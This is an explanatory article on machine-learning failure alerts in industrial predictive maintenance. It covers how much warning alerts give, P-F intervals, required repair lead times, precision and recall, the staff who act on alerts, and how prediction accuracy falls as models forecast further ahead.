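# Machine-learning alerts in industrial maintenance: warning time, false alarms and human oversight

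## What a failure alert says and who acts on it

Predictive maintenance means repairing equipment when its condition points to a coming failure, rather than after it breaks or on a fixed schedule. Sensors on a pump, turbine or truck record vibration, temperature, pressure, flow or electrical current. In older systems, an engineer sets a limit for each reading. A machine-learning model learns patterns from past data, often across many readings at once, and uses them to score new readings. When the score passes a threshold, someone receives an alert.

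Before an alert can prevent a failure, someone has to believe it, inspect the machine, find the part and get the machine stopped. These steps use up the time left before the machine fails, so a correct alert can still come too late to be useful, as the history of a single bearing shows.

### One bearing, from first change to failure

A centrifugal pump moves liquid with a spinning wheel on a shaft, and rolling bearings hold the shaft in place. Poor lubrication or overload can damage the bearings. *Monitoring and Predictive Maintenance of Centrifugal Pumps Based on Smart Sensors* describes the usual course of this damage, in which the rolling parts pit and peel, the pump begins to vibrate, and the bearing often heats up as the wear gets worse.

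How early anyone can detect a failing bearing depends on the instrument and the measure used. Eitnier, who works for a sensor maker, divides bearing failure into four stages in *Two Minute Tips*. Ultrasound can detect the first stage, when better lubrication may still prevent permanent damage. Vibration monitoring typically detects the problem only from the second stage on, when the damage is irreversible. The instrument company Brüel & Kjær cautions that a bearing's overall vibration often rises only in the final stages, so tracking that figure alone gives a late warning. Comparing the vibration at each frequency gives an earlier warning.

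In maintenance engineering, the potential failure is the first point at which a given method can detect a developing fault. The functional failure is the point at which the equipment no longer does its job to the required standard. This may come before anything breaks. For example, a pump that still turns but no longer delivers the flow the process needs has functionally failed. The time between the two points is the P-F interval, a term that Assetivity's *Is the PF Interval relevant in the world of big data?* credits to the maintenance writer John Moubray. Each P-F interval is specific to one fault and one detection method.

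Engineers partly choose both ends of the P-F interval. ReliaSoft's *On-Condition Maintenance Using P-F Interval or Failure Detection Threshold (FDT)* gives the example of refinery pipes that slowly clog. Engineers counted a pipe as failed at 5 inches of clogging and set the warning level at 3.5 inches. The P-F interval averaged about two and a half months across five pipes. A lower failure limit would have shortened the interval for the same pipes.

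Suppose the pump bearing's wear becomes detectable in week 0, the model's score passes the threshold in week 4, and the pump fails in week 9. The team would need three weeks from the alert to finish the repair.

| Week | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | Potential failure: vibration analysis can first detect the wear |
| 4 | Alert |
| 6 | Last point at which the team can start and still finish in time |
| 9 | Functional failure |

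The P-F interval is nine weeks, and the lead time, from the alert to the functional failure, is five. The team needs three weeks to respond, which is the required lead time. That leaves an intervention window of two weeks after the alert, in which the team can start a response and still finish it before the failure. If nobody reads the alert until week 7, the team has missed the window, even though the pump will run for another two weeks and may seem fine.

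Nobody in the plant knows in week 4 that the failure will come in week 9. Only some models try to estimate the failure date.

### Three kinds of model output

Failures are rare, and many plants have too few on record to train a model on. They can instead train the model only on data from healthy operation. The model learns how the readings normally move together and outputs an anomaly score, which measures how far the current readings are from that pattern.

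Roelofs, Guevara Bastidas and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Predictive Maintenance in District Heating Substations*, built models of this type from the records of 93 substations, which pass heat from a district network into buildings. Their neural network compresses the readings and then reconstructs them, with larger errors when the behaviour is unfamiliar. The size of the error determines the anomaly score. A counter goes up with each anomalous ten-minute reading and down with each normal one, and the system flags a problem only when the counter reaches a set level. This is a version of what engineers call a persistence rule, which requires the score to stay high for a set number of readings before it becomes an alert. At one substation, the models flagged a failing pump about ten hours before the customer reported having no heat. At another, the counter climbed a day before the customer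 complained of having no hot water, which was caused by a controller in night mode.

An anomaly score shows a planner that a machine is behaving unusually now, but not when it will fail or whether the cause is a worn part or a wrong setting. Roelofs and colleagues also rank the readings that deviate most, which helps an engineer find the cause. The size of the deviation does not show how much time is left either. In *Predictive Maintenance of Boiler Feed Water Pumps Using SCADA Data*, a study based on routine readings from a plant's control system, a threshold of three standard deviations would have exposed a leaking relief valve three months before staff recorded the fault, but the temperature deviation on a bearing that failed jumped suddenly after a period of downtime. Assetivity says it is generally hard to know how much warning a given alarm level provides with machine-learning models,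 because working it out takes a long record of failures.

A model trained on examples of failures can estimate the probability of failure within a set period, such as the next 14 days. Benamirouche, Ziou and Fass (2026), in *A Transferable Autologistic Model for Predicting Rare Failures in Heterogeneous Equipment*, trained such a model on 17 simulated refrigerators and tested it on ten others. After they adapted it to each test refrigerator, its alarms began an average of 101 hours before the failures it detected. The simulation builds a period of gradual decline into every failure, so this is evidence that the method works when there is gradual decline to detect, but it doesn't show how much warning to expect with a real refrigerator.

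A probability with a horizon gives the planner a rough deadline but doesn't show when within the horizon the failure will happen, because training counts a failure tomorrow and a failure on day 14 the same. A model trained on a two-day horizon learns to raise its output in the last two days before a failure, which doesn't help a team that needs three weeks. The stated probability may also differ from the actual chance of failure. Benamirouche and colleagues give failures extra weight in training because they are so rare. This common step tends to push the probabilities up, so somebody should compare them with actual outcomes before a planner treats "30%" as three in ten.

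Remaining useful life, an estimate of the time left before functional failure, seems closest to what a planner wants, because a figure such as "twenty-three days" can go straight into a schedule. Its meaning depends on the labels used to train the model. In *When Linear RUL Labels Disagree with Vibration Degradation*, Mousaei Shir-Mohammad, Tavakoli and colleagues (2026) point out that researchers usually construct these labels themselves in bearing tests. The most common label falls in a straight line from the start of the test to the end, but the vibration of many bearings changes little for a long time and then changes fast. A model trained on the straight line therefore has to predict a decline before the signal contains one. Mousaei Shir-Mohammad and colleagues instead use a three-stage curve that follows the vibration more closely, and they state that this curve describes the state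 of wear and does not measure time. A planner who sees "remaining life: 40%" should check whether the figure refers to time or wear.

The estimates also tend to be least accurate when there is most time to act on them. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning Framework for Remaining Useful Life Prediction in Turbofan Engines* (2025) reports a typical error (root mean square) of about 19 operating cycles when more than 80 cycles remained, 13 when between 80 and 30 remained, and 5 from there to the end. The paper calls this profile ideal for practical use. That is true for a team that can act within 30 cycles, but one that needs 60 must act while the error is still two or three times as large as it will be in the last 30.

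A single number for remaining life also does not show how uncertain the estimate is. *Regime-Dependent Value of CVaR in Preventive Maintenance Scheduling under RUL Uncertainty* (2026) notes that when the estimates are poor, two machines may fail in the opposite order to the one predicted, which is a problem for a planner with only one crew. *Leaf It to Renewal* (2025) therefore starts from a full probability distribution of the remaining life and uses it to choose, at regular intervals, between doing nothing and taking a preventive step, which is replacing the part in one setting and ordering a spare in another. A planner can also use such a distribution to find the probability of failure before any given date.

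### When an alert is right, late or wrong

A threshold turns any of these outputs into an alert or silence. For remaining useful life, the alert comes when the estimate drops below a set number of days. For the bearing that fails in week 9, an alert in week 4 is a usable warning, because it gives a lead time of five weeks and the team needs three. An alert in week 7 is a late warning. It is correct and may still let the team prepare for the breakdown, but it comes too late for the planned repair to prevent it. If no alert comes before week 9, the result is a missed failure. On a pump with no developing fault, an alert is a false alarm and no alert is correct silence.

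Two ratios summarise most of this:

- Precision is the share of alerts that are correct: usable and late warnings, divided by all alerts.
- Recall is the share of failures that were alerted: usable and late warnings, divided by all failures.

In the refrigerator test, the adapted model detected 54 of 59 failures and raised 13 false alerts. Its recall was 92%, and if each detected failure counts as one alert, its precision was 81%. A model can also have high recall and very low precision. *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (2026), a study of failing graphics processors in computing clusters, compares its own system with a model called ChatTime, which caught every case of one type of error and also flagged 121 healthy cases. ChatTime's recall for that error was 100%, but its precision was under 5%, or about one correct alert in 21.

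Late warnings count as successes in both ratios, so a model can score well on both without ever giving the team enough time. Definitions of a false alarm also differ. Benamirouche and colleagues count any period above the threshold as a false alarm if no failure occurs within the horizon, so an early alert on a real but slow fault would count against the model.

In a hypothetical plant with 200 pumps, a model scores every pump once a week, and ten pump bearings fail each year. The model produces 10,400 scores a year, and nearly all of the correct ones raise no alert. A model that never raised an alert would look right almost every week but miss all ten failures, which is why precision and recall both leave out cases where the model correctly raises no alert.

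### The people between the alert and the repair

Job titles vary, and in a small plant one person may do three of these jobs, but the decisions are much the same everywhere.

A monitoring analyst usually sees the alert first, sometimes from a remote centre that watches many sites, and decides whether to pass it on. GE Vernova's *Manage Alerts* describes software in which the analyst can mark an alert as valid, as false, as a sensor problem or as the result of an outage, among other labels. A sensor problem may lead to a separate repair job. GE's *M&D Analyst Typical Workflow* sets service targets, though actual times may differ. The analyst should send the customer's control room a recommendation on a priority alert within 30 minutes, while a complex case may take 24 hours and a consultation with engineers on site.

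The reliability engineer decides what the fault probably is, how fast it could get worse and how to respond, which may mean a repair or just another measurement. The engineer can often change the alert threshold too. A planner then schedules the work and arranges parts, labour and access, and is likely to be the first to find out if a needed part is out of stock.

In Oracle's *Working with Condition-Based Alerts*, a maintenance coordinator sends a technician to investigate and decides whether to create a work order only after the technician reports back. The technician is the only person in this sequence who touches the machine. Inspecting first protects the plant from needless repairs but uses up some of the warning time.

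Normally, none of these people can stop the pump for a planned repair on their own authority. The operations manager decides when production can do without it, whether to run it more gently until then, and whether to accept the risk of keeping it running. Even an analyst who is quite sure of a fault may have to persuade a manager whose targets depend on the pump running.

### Why these alerts are not control-room alarms

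The process industries' alarm standards, ISA-18.2 and IEC 62682, define an alarm as a signal to the operator about an abnormal condition that needs a timely response. exida's *When is an alarm not an alarm* explains that a message is not an alarm if it is meant for a maintenance technician or if nobody needs to act on it urgently. exida's *Alarm Management* adds that every alarm must have a defined operator response. The standards use "alert" for a notification that requires assessment or action but doesn't meet the criteria for an alarm, and ISA's *Guidelines for Non-alarm Notifications* (2023) extends the term to notifications for people other than the operator. An ISA technical report carried by GlobalSpec notes that notifications from predictive models are often alerts in this sense because they are not immediately urgent.

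Keeping failure alerts off the operator's alarm screen protects the operator's attention. IChemE's *Alarm Management Practical Guide* (2021) cites an average of one alarm every ten minutes as acceptable in normal running. A message about a bearing expected to last another five weeks would distract the operator from problems that need a response before the next alarm.

Some predictions should go to control-room operators. In *Short-Horizon Predictive Maintenance of Industrial Pumps Using Time-Series Features and Machine Learning*, Alghtus, Gannan and colleagues (2025) used data from a petrochemical pump in Qatar to predict, 5 to 30 minutes ahead, that a reading would leave its usual range. Given an hour of past readings, their best model caught 69% of these episodes five minutes ahead and 49% thirty minutes ahead. An operator might use this warning to reduce the load or switch to a standby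 pump, but it is too short to order and fit a bearing. Dugan reports in *Leveraging Plant Process Data for Advanced Analytical Diagnostics* that the monitoring centre at Luminant, an American power company, passes emergent equipment problems directly to control-room operators.

*Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions in the Chemical, Oil & Gas*, guidance from the British safety regulator HSE, gives equipment reliability as an example of a general alarm class. It separates this class from alarms that a site relies on to prevent a major accident, which have extra requirements for documentation, training, maintenance and testing.

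## Work out how much warning the repair needs

A plant can work out its required lead time before it has a model, because that time depends on its storeroom, suppliers, crews and production schedule. Most of it is spent waiting. In the fleet of 200 pumps, fitting a new bearing takes one day, but the team allows 18 days from the alert to the finished job.

| Step | What happens | Days |
|---|---|---|
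| Data delay and review | The score reaches the analyst, who rules out a bad sensor or an outage | 2 |
| Diagnosis and work order | An engineer finds the likely fault and a planner writes up the job | 3 |
| Parts | The new bearing arrives | 7 |
| Production slot, people and tools | The team waits until production can spare the pump, and books fitters and lifting gear for that day | 5 |
| Repair | The fitters replace the bearing and test the pump | 1 |
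| Total | | 18 |

The three weeks in the earlier example of a single bearing are this figure in whole weeks.

Readings can take hours to reach the model, as when an aircraft sends them only after landing. This delay is part of the required lead time if the software dates the alert by the reading, but not if it dates the alert by when the analyst received it, because the delay has then already been subtracted from the measured lead time. GE's target of reviewing priority alerts within 30 minutes suits a monitoring centre with someone always on shift, but a plant whose only analyst works weekdays needs to allow two days before review even starts for an alert that arrives on a Saturday morning.

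People and tools can take far longer to arrive than they do at the pump plant. Koukoura, Scheu and Kolios (2021), in *Influence of extended potential-to-functional failure intervals through condition monitoring systems*, modelled a wind farm 80 km out at sea. For a minor gearbox repair, a crew boat is ready almost at once and reaches the turbine in about two hours, and the work takes eight hours, for a total of about ten. Replacing the gearbox needs a jack-up vessel, a crane ship that stands on the seabed on legs. The vessel takes 960 hours to mobilise and four to sail to the turbine, and the replacement takes 231 hours of work. That comes to almost 50 days, not counting any wait for calm weather or for the new gearbox. The required lead time therefore depends on the response, so one gearbox can have several.

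Field records are the best basis for estimating how long a repair will take. Walgern (2025) analysed repair times and resource use at more than 1,000 wind turbines, over more than 4,200 operating years. Past outages are a rougher guide, but most plants have them on file. *A Scalable Predictive Maintenance Model for Detecting Wind Turbine Component Failures* (2019) describes an Italian turbine that was out of service for 36 days after its operators found a generator bearing fault on 26 June 2016. A model later run on the old data flagged the bearing on 26 April, 61 days earlier than the operators. If a planned replacement had taken as long as the outage, there would have been about 25 days to spare. The real margin could have been larger, because the turbine could have kept running for part of the wait for repair, or smaller, because someone would first have had to review and diagnose an early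 alert.

### Why the sum of the averages is too short

When steps run one after another, adding their average times gives the average time for the whole job. Often, close to half of jobs take longer than that. A team that used this average as the required warning time would therefore call an alert usable even when the repair had little better than an even chance of finishing in time.

Late parts distort the average most. Suppose nine bearing orders in ten arrive in the planned 7 days, and the tenth takes 28 because the supplier has run out. The average delivery time is then 9.1 days, which brings the average for the whole job to 20.1 days. But if the other steps go to plan, nine jobs in ten take 18 days and the tenth takes 39.

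In this example, 18 days is the 90th percentile, the time within which nine jobs in ten finish. With ten bearing failures a year, the plant should expect an 18-day warning to come too late about once a year. To cover 95% of jobs, it would need 39 days of warning. It could also keep a spare bearing in stock, which removes the delivery step and cuts the job to 11 days.

The simplest way to find the percentile is to time whole jobs, from alert to finished work, and sort them. Adding up the 90th percentile of every step usually gives too long a figure, because a slow diagnosis, a late part and a full production schedule seldom hit the same job. At ten jobs a year, however, the slowest tenth is a single job. A planner with so few records can simulate the total:

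1. Draw a time for each step from that step's own records.
2. Add the steps that run in sequence, and take the longest of any that overlap.
3. Repeat this several thousand times and read off the 90th percentile.

The draws should keep together delays that tend to coincide, such as those during a holiday when both the supplier and the crew are away.

### Which steps can overlap

The total is 18 days if each step starts only after the previous one ends. The planner could instead book the production slot while the bearing is on its way, or the engineer could order the bearing as soon as the review suggests a bearing fault, before the full diagnosis.

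| How the team works | Part takes 7 days | Part takes 28 days |
|---|---|---|
| One step after another | 18 days | 39 days |
| Slot booked while the part is on its way | 13 days | 34 days |
| Part ordered after the review, slot booked after the diagnosis | 11 days | 31 days |

Both shortcuts carry a risk. If the bearing arrives late, the plant may have freed a slot for nothing, and if the diagnosis points to something else, the plant has bought a bearing it didn't need. An unneeded gearbox would be a much more expensive mistake than a standard bearing, which will fit another pump later.

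Averages are also more misleading when waits overlap. Suppose the wait for the part and the wait for the slot are each either 5 or 9 days, independently and with equal chance. Each wait averages 7 days, but the repair needs both the part and the slot, and three times in four at least one of them takes 9 days. The average wait for both is therefore 8 days.

The planning figure for the pump fleet stays at 18 days because its team does the repair steps one after another. Overlapping the steps saves little time when one takes much longer than the others. If a part has a 28-day lead time, for example, even the fastest arrangement takes a month.

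### When the part takes years

Large power transformers, which change the voltage between the grid and a power station or big plant, are an extreme case. Boucher, Thomas and Mendrek-Laske report in *Mind the gap* that the average US delivery time for a power transformer was 128 weeks, even after falling by ten weeks in one quarter. Switchgear, the equipment that switches and protects circuits, took 44 weeks. According to Power Magazine, the transformer figure comes from a survey by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie in the second quarter of 2025.

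Other recent figures differ, partly because they cover different sizes and markets. The International Energy Agency's *Building the Future Transmission Grid* (2025) reports waits of up to four years for large units, based on a survey of manufacturers and other large companies. pv magazine USA (May 2026) reported the same upper figure from PwC analysts. Rystad Energy's *Grid Equipment Market Outlook* gives more than 12 months for most units and more than 24 for the largest. Any of these figures could be wrong by a year for a given order, so a planner needs a current quote for the exact unit.

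The quote also needs a date, because delivery times change. NIAC's *Addressing the Critical Shortage of Power Transformers* (2024), a draft from the council that advises the US president on infrastructure, cites a rise in average delivery times from around 50 weeks in 2021 to 120 in 2024. A plant that set its required lead time in 2021 and didn't update it would have been about 70 weeks short by 2024.

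No alert is likely to cover a wait of 128 weeks, or about 900 days. The longest forecast Begun and Schlickewei found in a review of wind turbine studies was 450 days. Before any alert arrives, the owner has to decide whether to have a spare transformer. With a spare on site, the warning only has to cover the time to diagnose the fault, arrange the outage and swap the units.

### What longer warning is worth when weather controls access

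Koukoura and colleagues built their offshore model to measure how much earlier warnings improve availability, the share of time in which turbines can run. They simulated 80 turbines over 25 years, with wind and waves based on ten years of measurements at sea. Failures occurred at random in seven systems, including the gearbox, generator and blades. Four crew boats handled repairs and one jack-up vessel handled replacements. Each type of vessel had to wait when the waves exceeded its limit.

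They varied the wave limits and the alarm timing, and ran each combination 50 times. They set the timing as a percentage of each system's mean time to failure. At 100%, the alarm comes at about the moment of failure. Lower values mean the system responds only after the failure, and higher values mean it gives advance warning. The results are the average change in availability, in percentage points.

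| Alarm timing | Boats, 1.2 m limit | Boats, 1.5 m | Boats, 2 m | Jack-up, 1.7 m limit | Jack-up, 2 m | Jack-up, 2.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −1.69 | −0.99 | −0.33 | −1.15 | −0.21 | −1.35 |
| 100% | 0.03 | 0.09 | −0.02 | −0.05 | −0.14 | −0.05 |
| 120% | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.27 | 0.02 | 1.02 | 0.74 |
| 130% | 1.15 | 1.41 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 1.48 |
| 140% | 2.18 | 1.63 | 0.45 | 0.69 | 1.04 | 1.79 |

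A gain of 2.18 points adds about eight days of running per turbine per year, and a gain of 0.45 points adds less than two. The crew-boat results make sense because boats that can sail only in low waves spend more time in port, so it helps more to know about a fault while there is still a calm day to sail. Koukoura and colleagues conclude that longer warning matters most where access is most restricted.

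The jack-up results show the opposite pattern, with the largest gain at the loosest limit. One possible reason is that a replacement needs a long calm spell, which a vessel with a strict limit may not get even with plenty of notice. Chance may also contribute. At the 2 m limit, the jack-up gain falls by half between 120% and 130% and then recovers, although a longer warning should not reduce the gain. The crew-boat limits in the results also don't match those the paper lists for its scenarios. The general finding that earlier alarms help is more reliable than the exact gains.

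Operators can't use the results to set a target in days, because 140% means a different amount of warning for each system. The model also leaves out false alarms, each of which could send a boat out unnecessarily, so the gains are what a perfectly accurate system might achieve.

### One alert, several deadlines

A team that can't finish the repair in time can often still do something useful. Suppose the operations manager at the pump plant agrees to a lower load on the day the review ends, a technician can take an extra vibration measurement a day later, and the manager stops a pump early only after the diagnosis confirms the fault. Each response then has its own required lead time and intervention window.

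| Response | Required lead time | Window if the pump fails 25 days after the alert | Window if it fails after 10 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce the load | 2 days | 23 days | 8 days |
| Make an extra inspection | 3 days | 22 days | 7 days |
| Stop the pump in a controlled way | 5 days | 20 days | 5 days |
| Have the new bearing on site | 12 days | 13 days | None |
| Finish the planned repair | 18 days | 7 days | None |

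A lower load can slow some kinds of wear and so delay the failure, though nobody should count on extra days without evidence for that fault. An inspection may spare the plant an unnecessary repair, but it doesn't protect the pump. A controlled stop prevents the bearing from breaking up at full speed, which can damage the shaft and seals, but the plant loses production. If the manager stops the pump on day 5, it is out of service for eight days, because the replacement bearing arrives on day 12 and the fitters finish on day 13.

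Ordering a part before the failure can help even if the part arrives afterwards. If delivery takes a week and the pump fails on day 10, ordering the bearing on day 5 instead of day 10 cuts the wait after the failure from seven days to two.

An alert ten days ahead is therefore too late for the planned repair but early enough for three other responses. For the pump fleet, "usable warning" means at least 18 days, because the plant wants its alerts to leave time for planned repairs. A team that mainly wants to avoid breakdowns under load could set the figure at five days.

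### When more warning stops helping

For the pump fleet, the value of extra warning goes up in steps. Increasing the warning from 17 days to 18 makes the planned repair possible in nine cases out of ten. The next 20 days add little, but at 39 days the team can also finish the repair when the part is delayed. Beyond that, the planner mainly gains a choice of dates. If the plant shut down every 90 days anyway, a long enough warning would let the team do the repair during a shutdown and lose no production. If the part arrived by day 12 and the repair took one day, 103 days would always be enough, because the wait for a shutdown would be at most 90 days.

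Fraunhofer IWES, a German wind energy research institute, asked wind operators how much warning they need (the "indispensable" time) and how much they would like (the "desired" time). *Enhancing Wind Farm O&M with SCADA Data-Based Early Fault Detection* (Lichtenstein and von Maltzahn, 2024) presents the survey, which gives both times for each major component, onshore and offshore. It covers nine groups of components, from rotor blades and gearboxes to transformers and control systems. A maintenance team can ask the same two questions. The indispensable time is its required lead time, and anything between that and the desired time gives the planner room to choose a better date.

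The operators also rated recall about 1.5 times as important as precision, which means they would rather accept some false detections than miss faults. Lichtenstein and von Maltzahn put this weight, β, into a standard score that combines precision (P) and recall (R):

F = (1 + β²) / (1/P + β²/R)

With β at 1.5, a model with 90% recall and 60% precision scores 0.78, and one with 60% recall and 90% precision scores 0.67. The score does not depend on how early the detections come. How early a detection must come to count as correct is an open problem, according to the researchers.

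Published forecasts are a weaker guide to what operators need. *Data Requirements and Prediction Scaling for Long-Term Failure Forecasts in Wind Turbines* (Begun and Schlickewei, 2024) reports that operators commonly ask for at least two days' warning so they can choose a repair team and find and deliver parts. Two days is enough for a crew boat but far too little for a jack-up vessel. Of the 43 studies the paper found with forecasts of at least two days, six predicted failures less than 10 days ahead, 25 between 10 and 100 days, and 12 at least 100 days. Studies with more than about ten turbine-years of data rarely had forecasts much shorter than two weeks, which Begun and Schlickewei interpret as a sign of what the owners of large datasets demand.

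The forecasts level off at around 300 days, which suggests that about a year of warning may be enough, but it could also be that most faults can't be detected any earlier. Begun and Schlickewei took the best forecast from each study and disregarded false alarms and missed failures, so the longest times show what a model once achieved and may be far from what a planner could rely on. Contest rules also affected some of the times, because nine of the forecasts use an open dataset from a challenge by the energy company EDP that accepted only warnings of 2 to 60 days.

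A team that acts at once on a very early warning may replace a bearing months before it would have failed, losing those months of use. Estimates of remaining life also tend to be least accurate that far ahead. The team can avoid much of this loss by ordering the part, measuring the pump more often and leaving the repair until later, as long as someone keeps track of the open alert.

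## Find out how much warning the failure gives

The pump team needs 18 days from the alert to the finished repair. Whether it has that long depends on how fast the fault develops and how early the plant's instruments can detect it. A P-F interval such as "two months for a bearing" therefore means little unless it also names the detection method, such as vibration analysis.

### One bearing fault, four detection methods

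Charts used in maintenance training often show the signs of a failing rolling bearing in a fixed order, with a typical P-F interval for each.

| Method | Commonly quoted P-F interval |
|---|---|
| Vibration analysis | 1 to 9 months |
| Wear particles in the oil | 1 to 6 months |
| Audible noise | 1 to 4 weeks |
| Heat felt by hand | 1 to 5 days |

On these figures, vibration or oil analysis could give the pump team its 18 days of warning, noise might, and heat would not. But the figures are rules of thumb given without speed, load or bearing size, and a range of one to nine months is too wide to plan with.

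Measured cases are harder to find. In a Brüel & Kjær example, two high-frequency bands of a motor's vibration were already clearly raised six weeks before one of its bearings burnt out, so the warning lasted at least that long. Accendo Reliability's *Understanding Failure Fingerprints in Preventing Bearing Failure* describes the order of the signs but not their timing. At first, high-frequency vibration rises slightly and a trace of iron appears in the oil, while the temperature hardly changes. Once the surfaces start to pit, the bearing often runs 5 to 10 °C above normal and may click or grind. A temperature sensor might therefore respond at about the time the noise starts, which is earlier than the charts suggest a hand on the housing would feel the heat.

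The order can also change with the type of bearing. In a journal bearing, the shaft turns on a film of oil instead of balls or rollers. North American Clean Energy's *Curtailing Catastrophe* reports that vibration monitoring often misses early wear in these bearings, and that sensors for metal particles in the oil detect it first.

"Oil analysis" also covers more than one method. The standards body ASTM (2017) notes that most users choose their oil tests mainly to check the condition of the oil, so the tests are less likely to detect damage to the bearing surfaces. Machinery Lubrication (2014) recommends taking samples from the machine's return line and keeping the oil clean, so that weak signs of wear stand out sooner. A plant that samples carelessly will have a shorter P-F interval than one that samples well, even with the same bearings and laboratory.

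A plant's own failure records are a better guide than a chart. For the clogging refinery pipes, ReliaSoft fitted a curve to each pipe's measurements to estimate when the clogging passed the warning level and then the failure level. The five intervals between these levels ranged from 2.17 to 2.95 months, with an average of 2.48. Three were below the average, the shortest by about nine days, so a planner should work from the low end of the range. Without such measurements, ReliaSoft accepts the judgement of people who design, make or run the equipment, if they estimate one failure mode at a time.

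### Slow wear, fast cascades and sudden events

A model is most useful when a fault grows slowly and leaves a trend in the data. One example is the loosening of stator wedges, the strips that hold the windings in place in a wind turbine's generator. The patent application *Method and System for Early Fault Detection in a Wind Turbine Generator* (2025) explains that a damaged wedge causes a small vibration each time one of the rotor's bars passes it. With 86 bars and 1,500 revolutions per minute, this happens 2,150 times a second, so software can monitor that one frequency. The application estimates that this gives three to six months of warning, and possibly up to twelve. Later the damage speeds up, and audible noise, heat and smoke follow before the generator fails.

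Other faults go from the first sign to failure within minutes or hours. *Predicting Machine Failures from Multivariate Time Series* (Pinciroli Vago, Forbicini and Fraternali, 2024) plots a typical case from a refrigerator that stores blood. Its power use rises and falls back, the evaporator temperature jumps and then drops by about 40 °C, and the stored product warms up, all within about two hours. An alert can prompt an operator to step in or move the blood, and on some machines it can trigger an automatic stop, but there is no time to order a part. To get that much warning, the plant would have to find an earlier, slower cause, such as a condenser that gradually clogs with dust.

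Some events, such as a lightning strike or a forklift hitting a pipe, have no precursor in the machine. No model can give useful warning of them from the machine's own readings, so the plant has to rely on spares, standby equipment and physical protection. Pinciroli Vago and colleagues found a less extreme case in a machine that wraps pallets in plastic film. Its most frequent alert came from the emergency button, which operators often pressed to switch the machine off quickly. The researchers dropped this alert from the study because it depended so heavily on what people did.

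A failure can also seem sudden because nobody is tracking the right quantity. WindEurope's *Presentations* (2025) include a model of heat damage to the insulation of generator windings. It uses Miner's rule, which adds up the share of life that each stress cycle consumes:

D = n₁/N₁ + n₂/N₂ + …

Here n is the number of cycles at a given severity, and N is the number the insulation could survive at that severity. Failure becomes likely as D approaches 1. At two wind farms, the failed turbines had accumulated more damage than the others. A few very hot events in the months before failure accounted for most of their damage, although the overall spread of temperatures looked normal. The damage total can help an engineer decide which generators to inspect first, but it doesn't give a failure date.

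### From the P-F interval to the warning received

A team never receives the whole P-F interval as warning. Three delays come off it first:

Lead time = P-F interval − wait for the next reading − detection delay − data delay

The detection delay is the extra time before the fault is bad enough for the model's score to pass the threshold, plus any time added by a persistence rule. The data delay is the time a reading takes to reach the model and get a score. The pump team's 18 days start at the alert, so they don't include any of these delays.

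The pump bearing in the earlier example had a P-F interval of nine weeks, or 63 days. Suppose that once the wear becomes detectable, it must grow for another 21 days before the score can pass the threshold. The plant could send a technician round once a month with a handheld vibration meter, whose readings take three days to upload and score. Alternatively, it could fit permanent sensors and score each pump either weekly, as is done across the fleet now, or continuously.

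| | Monthly round | Weekly scoring | Continuous scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-F interval | 63 days | 63 days | 63 days |
| Longest wait for a reading | 30 days | 7 days | 0 days |
| Detection delay | 21 days | 21 days | 21 days |
| Data delay | 3 days | 0 days | 0 days |
| Shortest lead time | 9 days | 35 days | 42 days |
| Longest lead time | 39 days | 42 days | 42 days |

With weekly scoring, the shortest lead time is the five weeks in the earlier example. With the monthly round, the average lead time of 24 days is enough, but the wait is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 30 days, and the warning is usable only if the wait is 21 days or less. That happens seven times in ten, so with ten bearing failures a year, the plant should expect about three late warnings, even if the model detects every fault.

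Continuous monitoring removes the wait for a reading. It also makes confirmation faster, since a second high reading takes another month on a monthly round but only an hour with hourly data. However, it does not lengthen the P-F interval, so a different bearing fault with a P-F interval of 30 days and the same detection delay would give only nine days' warning, even with continuous scoring.

What you measure can therefore matter more than how often you measure it. If a bearing gets noticeably hot only five days before it fails, a temperature sensor that reports every minute can't give more than five days' warning, while the monthly vibration round gives at least nine.

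### How often to inspect

A common rule, which ReliaSoft takes from Moubray, is to space inspections half a P-F interval apart. At least two inspections then fall between the potential failure and the functional failure, and the first leaves at least half the interval to respond. ReliaSoft adds that the schedule must allow time for the repair and reflect how severe the failure would be.

The pump fleet shows why the repair time matters. Half of 63 days is about 31, so a monthly round follows the rule and still produces three late warnings a year. The plant can get a better answer by rearranging the lead-time formula:

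Longest inspection interval = P-F interval − detection delay − data delay − required lead time

For the pumps, this is 63 − 21 − 3 − 18 = 21 days. If technicians sometimes miss the signs, the plant should halve the figure to about ten days so that the next visit still comes in time. If some bearings fail 50 days after the wear becomes detectable, the limit for them is eight days, even if technicians never miss the signs.

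When repairs take less time, measurements can be less frequent. Keeping a spare bearing in stock cuts the required lead time to 11 days, which raises the maximum interval between measurement rounds from 21 days to 28. For a fleet of 200 pumps, this could save about four rounds a year, or roughly 870 measurements.

When the formula gives a few days, permanent sensors are likely to be more practical than frequent inspections. When it gives zero or less, no inspection schedule can guarantee a usable warning. The plant then needs a method that detects the fault earlier, a faster response, or a plan for coping with the failure.

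### What happens when the model has to look further ahead

Training a model to predict failures over a longer horizon gives more warning but usually makes its predictions worse. Pinciroli Vago and colleagues at Politecnico di Milano measured this effect on the wrapping machine, the blood refrigerator and a nitrogen generator, which separates nitrogen from compressed air.

Each model used between 10 and 35 minutes of past readings, called the reading window, to predict whether a particular alarm would occur in the period that followed, called the prediction window. The alarm was a protective trip of the platform motor's inverter on the wrapping machine, a high product temperature on the refrigerator, and a failure to build up pressure on the nitrogen generator. The models tested were logistic regression, random forests, support vector machines and three kinds of neural network.

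The score was macro F1, the average of the F1 for "failure" and the F1 for "no failure". F1 combines precision and recall with equal weight. A perfect model scores 1, and random guessing on balanced data scores about 0.5. These are the best scores for each prediction window, across all algorithms and reading windows.

| Prediction window | Wrapping machine | Blood refrigerator | Nitrogen generator |
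|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 0.861 | Not tested | Not tested |
| 30 minutes | 0.798 | 0.835 | 0.931 |
| 1 hour | 0.671 | 0.665 | 0.904 |
| 2 hours | 0.618 | 0.670 | 0.898 |
| 3 hours | 0.611 | Not tested | 0.868 |
| 4 hours | 0.575 | Not tested | Not tested |
| 5 hours | Not tested | Not tested | 0.848 |

At four hours, the best model for the wrapping machine did little better than guessing. The refrigerator's score fell sharply between 30 minutes and an hour, then levelled off. The nitrogen generator's score fell much less, probably because its faults resemble one another. The readings before its alarms were far more alike than those before the wrapping machine's. Two of the wrapping machine's faults set off the same alarm, but one followed a slow fall in film tension and the other followed a sudden acceleration of the platform with the tension unchanged.

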